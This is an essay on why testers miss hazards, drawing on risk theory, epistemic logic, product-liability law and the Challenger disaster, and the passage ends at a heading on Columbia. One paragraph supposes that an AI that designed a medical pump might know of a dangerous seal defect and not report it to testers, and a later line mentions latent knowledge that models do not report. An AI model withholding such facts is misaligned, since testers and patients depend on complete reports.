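# Hazards Someone Knew About and Hazards No One Knew About: Accidents, Organizations and AI-Designed Systems

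## Two ways testers can be ignorant of a hazard

Before a new aircraft, medical device or chemical plant goes into service, people look for ways it could do serious harm, but they do not find them all. *Unknown Risk* (Lindhout, 2019) describes a significant gap between the accident scenarios identified in companies' safety systems and the scenarios of actual major accidents. Sociologists, engineers and risk analysts have studied why testers miss hazards, and much of that work concerns who, if anyone, had the missing knowledge. In some accidents, a person or department already knew the fact that would have warned the testers, or a document recorded it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how an organization's structure can hide such facts even when nobody means to hide them, which she calls structural secrecy. In other accidents, no one knew the fact. The same question arises for machines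 and software that an AI has designed, where it is less obvious whom a tester would ask.

### One pump, two failures

An invented example is a hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein at a slow, steady rate. Its valve contains a small polymer seal. The maker's testers run the pump for thirty days, see no fault and approve it, but some patients need it for longer. After about forty days in contact with the drug's solvent, the seal swells, the valve sticks open, and a patient receives a fatal dose.

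Suppose that an engineer at the company that supplies the seals had seen the same polymer swell in the same solvent two years earlier, during a trial for another customer, and had filed a report that the pump maker's testers never heard about. Or suppose that nobody anywhere had left that polymer in that solvent for more than thirty days. The pump, the test and the death are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the supplier has a report on file.

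The *hazard* in this story is the valve's tendency to stick open after forty days. In general, a hazard is a property of a system that can cause serious harm under conditions the system may meet. The swelling of the polymer is a *design fact*, a truth about a system's construction or behavior that a tester would need to know to look for a given hazard. If the testers had known about the swelling, they would have run the pump for fifty days or picked another seal. A *tester* is anyone whose job is to find hazards before harm occurs, including the maker's staff, the official who certifies the pump and an outside evaluator whom the hospital hires. The pump would be an *AI-designed system* if an AI, rather than people, had largely chosen its structure or the code that runs it. The term also covers software whose training an AI largely chose.

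The two versions differ in whether the testers could have learned of the hazard by questioning everyone and reading every record. With the report in the supplier's files, they could have. Without it, they could have searched that thoroughly and still approved the pump. A hazard that such a search would have revealed is an *unknown known*, because the people assessing the risk did not know of it but someone else did. A hazard that no one knew of at the time is an *unknown unknown*.

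The question is deliberately unrealistic. No tester can question everyone, and a "yes" shows only where the knowledge was, not that the testers were careless. Even locating the knowledge can be difficult, because the supplier's engineer knew about a seal and may never have heard of the pump. Someone can recognize the hazard only by combining the engineer's fact with what the testers know about the valve. Knowledge of the hazard is therefore distributed knowledge, meaning what a group could work out by pooling what its members know.

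### Aven's three kinds of surprise

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the well-known phrase "unknown unknowns" at a news briefing in 2002. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, by Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, interprets an unknown unknown, for a single person, as a gap in their knowledge that they are unaware of. In that sense both versions of the pump involve an unknown unknown, since the testers had no idea that they were missing anything about the seal. The phrase then describes the testers' state of mind without taking the supplier into account.

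Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for an event that nothing in the past pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain as if they could have predicted it. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, instead defines it in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. The same event can therefore be a black swan for one person and not for another. The birds themselves astonished the sailor Willem de Vlamingh in Australia in 1697, but they did not astonish the Australians, as Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) point out in *Dragons, black swans and decisions*.

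Aven sorts these surprises into three kinds. Unknown unknowns are events that nobody knew could happen, such as the arrival of a new type of virus. Unknown knowns are events that others knew of but the analysts did not. The third kind is events that the analysts had thought of but judged too improbable to matter.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates the difference with John, who drinks from a container that normally holds water but one day holds poison. If other specialists knew that the poison could get into the container but John's risk analysts did not, the poisoning is an unknown known. If the analysts had listed the poison but ruled it out by a physical argument that assumed the wrong conditions, the poisoning belongs with the events judged too improbable.

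In Aven's terms, the pump with a report in the supplier's files is an unknown known, and the pump nobody had a report about is an unknown unknown. Events judged too improbable are a separate category, because a tester who has listed a hazard and crossed it off is not ignorant of it. Faulkner and colleagues illustrate the difference with roulette. A gambler who knows only European wheels, which have a single zero, doesn't know that American wheels also have a 00, and so never imagines the ball landing there. A gambler who thinks that 12 cannot come up because it came up on the last three spins has imagined the outcome but dismissed it through bad reasoning.

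Still, testers often misjudge a probability because they don't know some fact. Suppose the pump's testers had written "valve sticks open" on their list and then crossed it out because they believed that the seal's polymer does not swell. They would have assigned the hazard a low probability because of a false belief, and the dividing question would be whether anyone knew that the belief was false.

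The answer can change with time. Until around 1960, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, it was accepted knowledge that natural gas cannot explode in the open air. Experiments supported this, but the experimenters had used too little gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air, and that each has its own critical diameter, below which a continuous detonation will not occur. A tester who questioned everyone in 1955 would have come away reassured, and wrong. (The sociologist John Downer calls accidents that come from false but well-founded beliefs epistemic accidents.)

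The Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded in 2005. *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, by Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues, says that a belief that cold petrol vapour could not explode in the open air played a key role. But the safety expert Trevor Kletz later pointed out that similar explosions had already happened in New Jersey in 1983, in France in 1991 and in Italy in 1995. Someone who had read every record in 2005 would have found them. Much the same mistake was therefore an unknown unknown in 1955 and an unknown known fifty years later.

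### The dispute over the label

Two other Norwegian risk researchers, Haugen and Vinnem, objected to Aven's wide use of "black swan". In *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen* (2015), they propose keeping the term for unknown unknowns alone. They use cases to argue that the wider definition misleads people, and they consider it counterproductive for managing risk.

The pump shows how that could happen. If its maker calls the patient's death a black swan, the public will understand that no one could have known about the hazard, even though in one version of the case a phone call to the supplier would have saved the patient. Ale and colleagues think companies already use the term this way. They write that managers of large firms increasingly call their accidents black swans, and that the label has become "a convenient escape" for people who would rather not pay for safety beforehand or take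 the blame afterward. Their examples are a safety valve that someone welded shut and bolts that someone tightened without a torque wrench. The designers knew why the valve and the torque wrench were needed, and Ale and colleagues don't accept the current chief executive's ignorance as an excuse.

Experts also find the label hard to apply. Amyotte and colleagues collected published verdicts on six major industrial accidents and found that the same two authors had classed the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico as a black swan in 2012 but not in 2013. Many people called the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan, but Taleb rejected the description, according to *The black swan paradox* (Vermeulen, 2025). Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021) write in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans* that the relationship between the various metaphors for rare and extreme events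 "still remains unclear" despite considerable research.

Returning to the exchange with Haugen and Vinnem in *Risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2016) concedes that the black swan is "just a metaphor" and cannot replace precise concepts of risk, probability and knowledge. Its value is that it draws analysts' attention to what historical data and probabilities leave out. That is a good reason to discuss surprises of every kind, but only a weak reason to give them all one name. The better defence is in Aven's 2015 article, which treats the three kinds separately because they "require different types of measures".

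Haugen and Vinnem seem right about the word, but their complaint depends on the distinction Aven draws. A label that covers both pumps is misleading only because the two pumps require different responses, which nobody in this dispute denies.

Andrew Stirling of the University of Sussex raised a more basic doubt at a workshop that Aven chaired in Stavanger. According to a participant's account, *Black Swan workshop 20 February 2014* (2014), Stirling held that the point is to decide what to do, not to classify surprises. At the same workshop, however, the risk researcher Ortwin Renn gave a reason to think that the categories affect what people do. Companies, and departments within a company, often differ in what they know, Renn said, and passing the knowledge on may help. Renn distinguished those cases from "real" surprises, which are rare events with no precedent or pattern.

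### Asking and finding out

Ale and colleagues write that people can resolve many unknown knowns by asking around or doing research, but can do nothing about unknown unknowns.

They qualify their own point about asking. Any Australian could have told de Vlamingh about black swans, but he did not know that there were Australians. Testers who are unaware of a gap in their knowledge may not know whom to ask or what to ask about. The pump's testers were better placed than de Vlamingh because they knew who made the seal and could have requested every test report on the polymer, even without suspecting that it swelled.

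Their account of unknown unknowns is too gloomy. Nobody in 1955 could have looked up the truth about natural gas, but somebody could have set off a larger cloud of it, and eventually somebody did. In the version of the pump case in which nobody knew about the swelling, the testers could not have learned of it from another person, but a fifty-day run would have revealed it.

A fifty-day test would have caught the swelling in both versions, whereas asking the supplier would have caught it in only one. But asking takes a phone call, while the longer test takes nearly three extra weeks, and the testers would have had to guess that fifty days was long enough. A clean thirty-day run gives no reason to choose fifty days over five hundred. Regulators face the same choice on a larger scale. A law obliging suppliers to hand over their test reports would have saved the patient, but only if the report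 existed. A law requiring longer trials might have saved the patient in either case, but it would have been more burdensome, and its drafters would have had to choose a long enough trial.

Some safeguards work whether or not anyone knew about the hazard. A limiter that cuts off the flow above a fixed rate would protect the patient from a stuck valve regardless of what made it stick. Renn made a related point in Stavanger, that analysts cannot state the probability of a black swan but can examine how vulnerable their system is. The distinction between the two kinds of ignorance matters less where a limiter is cheap and somebody thinks of fitting one, but it matters a good deal when testers have to decide where to look next.

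Derbyshire and Aven (2024), in *Out of sight but still in mind*, propose that risk assessors record what they do not presently know about an event, its triggers and its consequences as a separate component of the assessment. They call this "unknowledge". For the pump, an entry might read "behavior of the seal after thirty days". This would be a real improvement on recording nothing, but the entry would be the same whether or not the supplier had a report. The assessors would still have to find out whether anyone else knew before they paid for an experiment.

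With an ordinary pump, testers can at least call the supplier. Suppose instead that an AI had designed the pump and chosen the polymer from thousands of candidates because it did well in simulations. No engineer compared the seals or wrote a report. The AI might still know about the swelling from its training data, and it might tell any tester who asked, or it might not report it. Or the simulations might have stopped at thirty days, in which case neither the AI nor any person would have known. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association considers unknown unknowns less likely where knowledge is strong and experience extensive, as in the petroleum industry. No one has that sort of experience with AI-designed systems, which is some reason to expect unknown unknowns from them. But an AI may also know many facts that no person knows, and then the hazards would be an unusual kind of unknown known, where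 only a machine has the knowledge. It is unclear which of the two would be more common in AI-designed systems.

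## What it takes for someone to have known

The supplier's engineer in the pump example had only part of the knowledge needed to see the hazard. Whether anyone knew of it therefore depends on what it means for a group to know something that no single member knows. Computer scientists needed an exact definition of this because they design networks in which each machine can act only on the information that has reached it. They found one in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge.

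### Four ways for a group to know

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ", where an agent may be a person or a machine and φ (phi) is any statement. An agent can know only what is true. The experts of 1955 who were sure that natural gas cannot explode in the open air did not know it, however good their evidence, because it is false.

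For a group of two agents, numbered 1 and 2, the main notions are as follows, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and".

| Notion | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Dφ | A person who had all the members' knowledge would know φ |
| Someone knows | Sφ = K₁φ ∨ K₂φ | At least one member knows φ |
| Everyone knows | Eφ = K₁φ ∧ K₂φ | Each member knows φ |
| Common knowledge | Cφ = Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ … | Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end |

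Each notion implies the ones above it in the table, and even the weakest, Dφ, implies that φ is true. But φ does not imply Dφ, because a statement can be true even if the group lacks the information to show it. This lets us define the two kinds of ignorance exactly. Let φ describe the hazard, and let the group be everyone in the world. The hazard is an unknown known if Dφ is true but the testers do not know φ. It is an unknown unknown if φ is true but Dφ is false.

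Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show that common knowledge affects what people can do. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father announces this, then asks repeatedly whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both answer no. The second time, both answer yes, because each has reasoned that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. The announcement told them nothing new about the mud, but they could not have worked out the answer without it, because it let each child learn that the other knew at least one of them was muddy. Telling them separately in private would not have done this. A design team could get stuck in the same way if every member had noticed a fault but assumed that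 the others had not.

### A valve, a cold test and four possible worlds

Suppose a valve engineer knows that a certain valve sticks in the cold but does not know whether the coming test will be cold. A test engineer knows that the test will be cold but knows nothing about the valve. Only cold can make the valve stick. Whether the valve sticks in the cold and whether the test will be cold are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers, which logicians call possible worlds.

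| World | Does the valve stick in the cold? | Is the test cold? | Does the valve stick in the test? | Who can rule this world out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real one) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither engineer |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | The test engineer |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | The valve engineer |
| 4 | No | No | No | Both engineers |

An agent knows a statement when it is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out. The valve engineer cannot rule out world 1, where the valve sticks during the test, or world 2, where it does not, so the valve engineer does not know that it will stick. The test engineer cannot rule out world 1 or world 3, and the valve does not stick in world 3, so the test engineer does not know either. If φ is "the valve will stick in the test", then Sφ (someone knows φ) is false, and so are Eφ (everyone knows φ) and Cφ (φ is common knowledge).

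The group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in every world that no member can rule out. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) expresses this as the intersection of the members' relations. Only world 1 remains, and the valve sticks there, so Dφ is true.

Whether a group has distributed knowledge depends on who is in it. Without the test engineer, worlds 1 and 2 both remain possible, and the group no longer has distributed knowledge of the hazard. Adding people can only rule out more worlds. The claim that "the company had the information" therefore means little until we specify which people and files count. The pump maker's staff did not have distributed knowledge of the hazard, but the staff and the supplier together did.

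Halpern and Moses call the move from distributed knowledge to knowledge that some member has "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock in a computer network. The machines together hold enough information to show that the network is deadlocked before any one of them does, and a detection program has to bring that information together. A tester who goes from office to office asking questions does much the same thing.

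### What the logic leaves out

Real testers have a harder time than the formula suggests, because it assumes members can pool their information freely. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, note that people sometimes describe distributed knowledge as what a group could know with "unlimited means of communication". They introduce a separate operator for what is true after the members have shared everything, because the two can differ. Before the engineers talk, they have distributed knowledge that the valve will stick and that the test engineer does not know it. After they talk, the test engineer does know it, so the second part is no longer true.

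A group may also not be allowed to pool what its members know, and *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) gives sensitive information as an example. In other cases, the members may lack the words for what they know. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) compares the intersection rule with a stricter definition, which requires that members be able to express what they share in the language of the logic. Some things meet the intersection rule but not the stricter definition. A rough workplace equivalent would be a fitter who can tell a bad valve by its feel but cannot explain how.

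The other idealization is perfect inference. An agent in the logic knows everything that follows from its information, but people do not. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis opens *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) with an example in which someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you do not know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94.

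When two engineers each know one fact about a valve, combining the facts is trivial, and the hard part is getting the engineers to talk. Psychologists study this difficulty with hidden-profile tasks, which a group can solve only by pooling facts that individual members hold. When there are thousands of scattered facts, it may be hard to see which ones belong together, even if all of them are public.

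### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, found a real example in the medical literature in 1986. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks, often in the cold, when too little blood reaches their fingers and toes. A few reports described unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells in these patients. Other articles, which did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible, as *EpiphaNet* recounts. Swanson connected these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

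Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, the phrase refers to published knowledge in separate fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. Both halves were available for anyone to read in a library. Swanson, who was not a physician, later found a similar overlooked link between magnesium and migraine.

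Together, the published pieces implied that fish oil lowers something that is high in Raynaud's patients. That was a reason to run a trial, but it did not establish that fish oil works. Evidence of a hazard is often like this. The supplier's report on the polymer would have given the pump's testers a reason to run a longer test, but not proof that a patient was going to die.

Putting all the pieces in one place is not enough either. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked everything in the medical literature with an indirect link to a given disease. When the program counted shared intermediate concepts, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more elaborate measure ranked them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The paper warns against judging such programs by whether they reproduce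 Swanson's findings, since Swanson had not searched in this way. But the rankings suggest that a warning can be in a good database and still have a thousand other candidates above it. A tester who already suspects that cold affects the valve can look for evidence of that one link, while a tester who asks only what might go wrong has to go through the whole list.

### Five steps from known to unknown

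The gaps between the logic and real people suggest a scale with five steps, here with the valve as the example.

1. Someone understood the hazard. An engineer knew that the valve would stick in the test and what would happen then.
2. Someone knew the design fact but not its danger. An engineer knew that the valve sticks in the cold, and had also seen the test plan, but never connected the two.
3. The pieces lay in different heads. The valve engineer knew about the valve and the test engineer knew about the temperature.
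4. A record contained the fact, but people had forgotten it or had never read it. The only trace of the valve's behavior was a report in an archive.
5. No one had it. Nobody had ever cooled the valve, and nothing that anyone had written down would have revealed how it behaved.

At step 2 the engineer had everything needed to see the danger, so perfect inference would turn step 2 into step 1. Step 3 is ordinary distributed knowledge. Step 4 is also distributed knowledge if the archive counts as a member of the group, which isn't so odd, since Halpern and Moses had in mind processors with memories. At step 5 even Dφ is false. So a hazard that the testers missed is an unknown known at steps 1 to 4 and an unknown unknown at step 5.

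The scale orders cases by how close any one person came to seeing the danger, not by how easily the testers could have found out. A keyword search may turn up a forgotten report in a minute, while two engineers at different companies may never meet. Many accidents will fit several steps because different people knew different amounts, so it is sensible to place each accident at the lowest-numbered step that the evidence supports.

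The scale does not cover why the knowledge never reached the testers. An engineer at step 1 may have warned people who did not listen, or the company may have made a disclosure decision, which is a deliberate choice about whether to tell testers, regulators or users a fact about the design. The scale also has no obvious place for latent knowledge, which is information that an AI model holds and can use but does not report.

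### Where European product law draws the line

Courts have to make a similar distinction when someone sues the maker of a product that injured them. Under the European directive of 1985 on defective products, producers had to pay for the harm that a defect caused even if they had done nothing wrong. Under Article 7(e), however, a producer was not liable if it proved that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risks defence.

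In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice considered whose knowledge counts. The British version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this would excuse any company that had taken its industry's usual precautions. The judges dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the law that way. But they set a demanding test, which includes the most advanced knowledge in any industry, whether or not the producer had it, provided that the knowledge was "accessible" at the time.

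Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with two researchers who study the same product, one at an American university who publishes in an international English-language journal, and one in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because "the brilliant Asian researcher" had discovered the defect. But he also held that a single isolated opinion that a product may be hazardous is enough to make the risk foreseeable.

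The Manchurian discovery belongs at step 1 of the five-step scale, because someone understood the defect and had published it. A court following Tesauro would still treat the manufacturer as though no one had known.

The example puzzled Mr Justice Burton, who quoted it in the English High Court's judgment in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001). He suggested that a better example of inaccessible knowledge would be unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory. The report in the pump supplier's files fits that description. On Burton's reading, the pump's maker could plead the defence whether or not the supplier had a report. The supplier would presumably have more trouble arguing that its own files were inaccessible. Burton did not have to settle any of this, because the producers in his case knew about the risk.

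The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Blood producers had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, between 1% and 3% of it in the United Kingdom. They could not tell which bags were infected, and according to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001), no screening test existed until 1989. Burton ruled that the defence did not cover the producers, because it applies only when the hazard itself is unknown. A producer who knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product is liable for the resulting harm, even if it cannot find the defect in any particular item.

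*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. (*Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December.) The directive expressly covers software. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

The development-risks defence remains, but the relevant knowledge now includes what people could have discovered while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send out software updates still has control. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in a program a year after its release. The manufacturer could have relied on the state of knowledge at release under the 1985 wording, but under the new wording it will probably have to explain why it did nothing after the flaw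 was published. A hazard can therefore move from step 5 to step 1 after the sale, and the manufacturer can then lose the defence.

Member states may also keep existing laws that make companies pay even for defects that nobody could have discovered, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

### What an American company knows

In the European defence, the group whose knowledge counts is roughly the scientific community. American criminal courts have had to decide what a single company knows, because many corporate crimes require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On thirty-one occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller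 several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena.

The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew all of it. In epistemic logic, this treats the employees' distributed knowledge (Dφ) as the company's own knowledge (Kφ). The bank objected that the instruction would let a jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The appeals court rejected the objection, reasoning that corporations divide knowledge among their employees and that a corporation knows the total of what its employees know.

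*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains the appeal of this collective knowledge doctrine. Without it, managers could separate employees so that nobody had full knowledge of a crime. The paper describes Bank of New England as such a case, but the evidence in the court's opinion doesn't fit that description well. A former teller testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned it from a head teller, who once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Branch managers and head tellers had also received an internal memo in May 1983 with instructions to report multiple transactions above $10,000 in a day. The jury acquitted the two head tellers who stood trial, but it had plenty of reason to think that individual employees understood the rule. Although the case is the best-known precedent for combining what different employees knew (step 3), its facts look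 more like step 1.

The doctrine has other limits. Pooling established only what the bank knew. The prosecution still had to prove that the bank had acted willfully, which required the jury to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. Courts have rarely used the doctrine. The law firm Covington, in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), writes that it appears "sporadically" in the case law, and Diamantis reports that most federal circuits still require prosecutors to find one employee who had all the necessary knowledge. The doctrine also pools only what a company's own employees know within the scope of their work, so it would not include what the engineer at the pump maker's supplier knew.

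Diamantis thinks both approaches are wrong. Requiring one fully informed employee rewards companies for spreading information thinly, while adding up everything employees know can turn carelessness with information into a crime. He proposes a sliding-scale test that depends on how much effort combining the information would have taken and how comparable companies would have handled it. If one extra line in the test plan would have brought the two engineers' facts together, and other manufacturers include that line, the company knew that the valve would stick. The company probably did not know if someone would have had to notice the 1,025th item on a list.

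## Structural secrecy: information hidden without anyone hiding it

The five-step scale does not explain why the testers never learned what someone else knew. The British sociologist Barry Turner looked for an explanation in how organizations handle information. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined the public inquiries into three disasters. In 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan. In 1968, an express train hit a truck carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic crossing at Hixon. In 1973, a fire killed 50 people at the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man.

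Turner argued that all three disasters had been developing for years, though such disasters seem sudden. At Aberfan, the valley lay in low cloud and nobody saw the tip begin to slide, according to *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009).

*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes the sequence he proposed for disasters. At first, an organization has settled beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misunderstand them. Eventually an incident combines with the accumulated problems, and the disaster begins. Turner thought the nature of that incident was relatively unimportant, because so much had already gone wrong. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs.

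For his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner analyzed 84 accident reports published by the British government over eleven years. As Choo (2008) recounts in *Organizational disasters*, somebody often had information that would have warned of the accident, but it was buried in irrelevant material, it arrived only at the moment of crisis, or the person who received it did nothing or could not fit the pieces together. Turner used the phrase "variable disjunction of information" (quoted in Management Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*) for situations in which several parties work on the same ill-defined problem with somewhat different information, and nobody brings it all together.

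In a later example from Choo, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues in July 2001 about an apparent effort by Bin Laden to send students to the United States for aviation training. The next month the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Choo thinks warnings like these had little effect because American intelligence officials expected an attack overseas. If so, giving both reports to one person might not have helped, since that person would probably have shared the expectation.

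In *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's list of reasons why warnings fail, which summarizes Turner's findings. The list includes information that is "completely unknown" as well as information that people had but did not assemble correctly. An incubation period can therefore end in an accident from a hazard that someone knew about or from one that no one knew about, and an investigator has to find out which. Diane Vaughan took from Turner the idea that investigators do this by finding out how knowledge was distributed in the organization before the accident. She spent about ten years doing so for the space shuttle Challenger.

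### What NASA's reviewers saw

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings in the joints kept hot gas from escaping. That morning was unusually cold, and the O-rings in one joint failed to seal. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded O-rings on earlier flights, but the shuttle had always come back.

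In *System Effects*, Vaughan defines structural secrecy as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from the people responsible for oversight. Specialization contributed to this. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings at four levels of the hierarchy in which anyone could challenge an engineering assessment. But senior administrators and specialists on other parts of the shuttle had to rely on the booster group for both the O-ring data and the analysis of it.

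The assessments also shrank as they moved up through the reviews. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. Vaughan (2004) reports in *Theorizing disaster* that by the top review the packages were down to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data and ambiguity had disappeared. Nobody had to remove them on purpose. The engineers at the bottom had concluded that the boosters were safe to fly, and a two-page summary of that conclusion had little room for the arguments against it.

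NASA also had safety staff whose job was to catch such problems, but they depended on the people they were supposed to check. The internal safety organization got its money and authority from NASA, had lost staff to budget cuts, and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently. Both learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classified it as serious.

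The engineers had not done so with the O-rings, and Vaughan attributes this to the way the evidence arrived. Some signals were mixed because the engineers found damage after a flight, made a fix, and then saw several flights without damage. Other signals were weak because the damage seemed to come from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Later, damage became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted. Because the engineers saw one flight at a time, the worsening problem was harder for them to see than it is for someone who looks at the whole series after the accident.

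### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan was writing about organizations that break rules, and the first volume of the official report seemed to give her a perfect case, in which NASA managers had knowingly violated safety rules to keep to a launch schedule. She went on to use over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified in public. She also interviewed many of the participants herself, including five key NASA managers in 1992, whose initial interviews lasted four to eight hours each.

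In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. For example, after severe O-ring damage in 1985, managers had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before every flight up to Challenger. The investigating commission took this to mean that managers had ignored an order not to fly. Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception once engineers had completed it.

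Words that alarmed outsiders often meant less inside NASA. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo. But "catastrophe" was an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and more than 700 of the shuttle's parts were in the same category as the boosters. Vaughan thinks managers and engineers therefore read the memo as restating what they already knew.

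Diane Vaughan abandoned her original hypothesis and concluded that the accident came from a mistake people made by following the rules. Her best evidence is the paperwork from before the accident, which shows that the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had themselves produced the charts describing the O-ring damage as an acceptable risk. Interviews with managers deserve less weight because they took place six years after seven people had died, and the managers had good reason to say they had believed the boosters were safe.

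### Everyone knew about the damage

"Everyone knew about the recurring O-ring damage," Vaughan writes, but they lacked a correct idea of how dangerous it was. The term "structural secrecy" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that news of the damage never left the booster group. Someone who asked around NASA in 1985 whether hot gas had eroded the O-rings would have heard "yes" in office after office. If asked whether the erosion could destroy a shuttle, the same people would have said that engineers had analyzed the risk and found it acceptable.

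Challenger therefore belongs at step 2 of the scale, where someone knew the design fact but not its danger, rather than step 1, where someone understood the hazard. It is an unusual case of step 2 because so many people knew the fact. More communication of the usual kind, such as another memo about erosion, would have done little good because its readers had already accepted the information in it.

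The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, believed that anyone could have inferred the danger. His argument appears in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), by Robert Allinson, who writes on management ethics. NASA had claimed a safety margin of three for the eroded O-rings. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through under an expected load. Even if the bridge still stands, it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, just as the boosters' designers did not intend the O-rings to erode. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman, using the record of past flights, put it at about 1 in 100. He was criticizing NASA, but his argument also supports placing Challenger at step 2, because it relied on facts that NASA already had.

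The astronauts are an important exception to Vaughan's "everyone." Allinson points out that nobody had told them. When the commission asked whether the astronaut office had known about the problem, its representative answered, "We were not aware of any concern with the O-rings." Vaughan's account explains why reviewers who had heard of the damage did not worry about it, but not why the people who would fly on the boosters had not heard of it.

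### How the damage became normal

Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual change in what NASA accepted. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analyzed it, decided how much damage the joint could tolerate, and declared the risk acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, that decision became a precedent, and engineers had to judge the next, slightly worse damage against a standard that already allowed some. Managers and engineers repeatedly went through this sequence and agreed on the result.

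Production pressure made it harder to stop. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget from the start, and NASA promised frequent, economical flights to keep its funding. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster in the ocean. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. Turner used the term "decoy" for a problem that draws attention away from a worse one.

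Schedule pressure alone does not explain the Challenger accident, because NASA did stop flights for problems that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. NASA put the schedule first only when the danger was ambiguous, and normalization had made the O-ring damage look ambiguous at worst. Structural secrecy then kept outsiders from correcting the engineers. When the reviewers above them approved a launch after seeing a short, confident summary, the engineers could take the approval and the safe flight that followed as further evidence that they were right. A thorough study of the joint might have interrupted this cycle, but NASA was reluctant to spend the time and money on a problem it considered minor.

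### Columbia, seventeen years later

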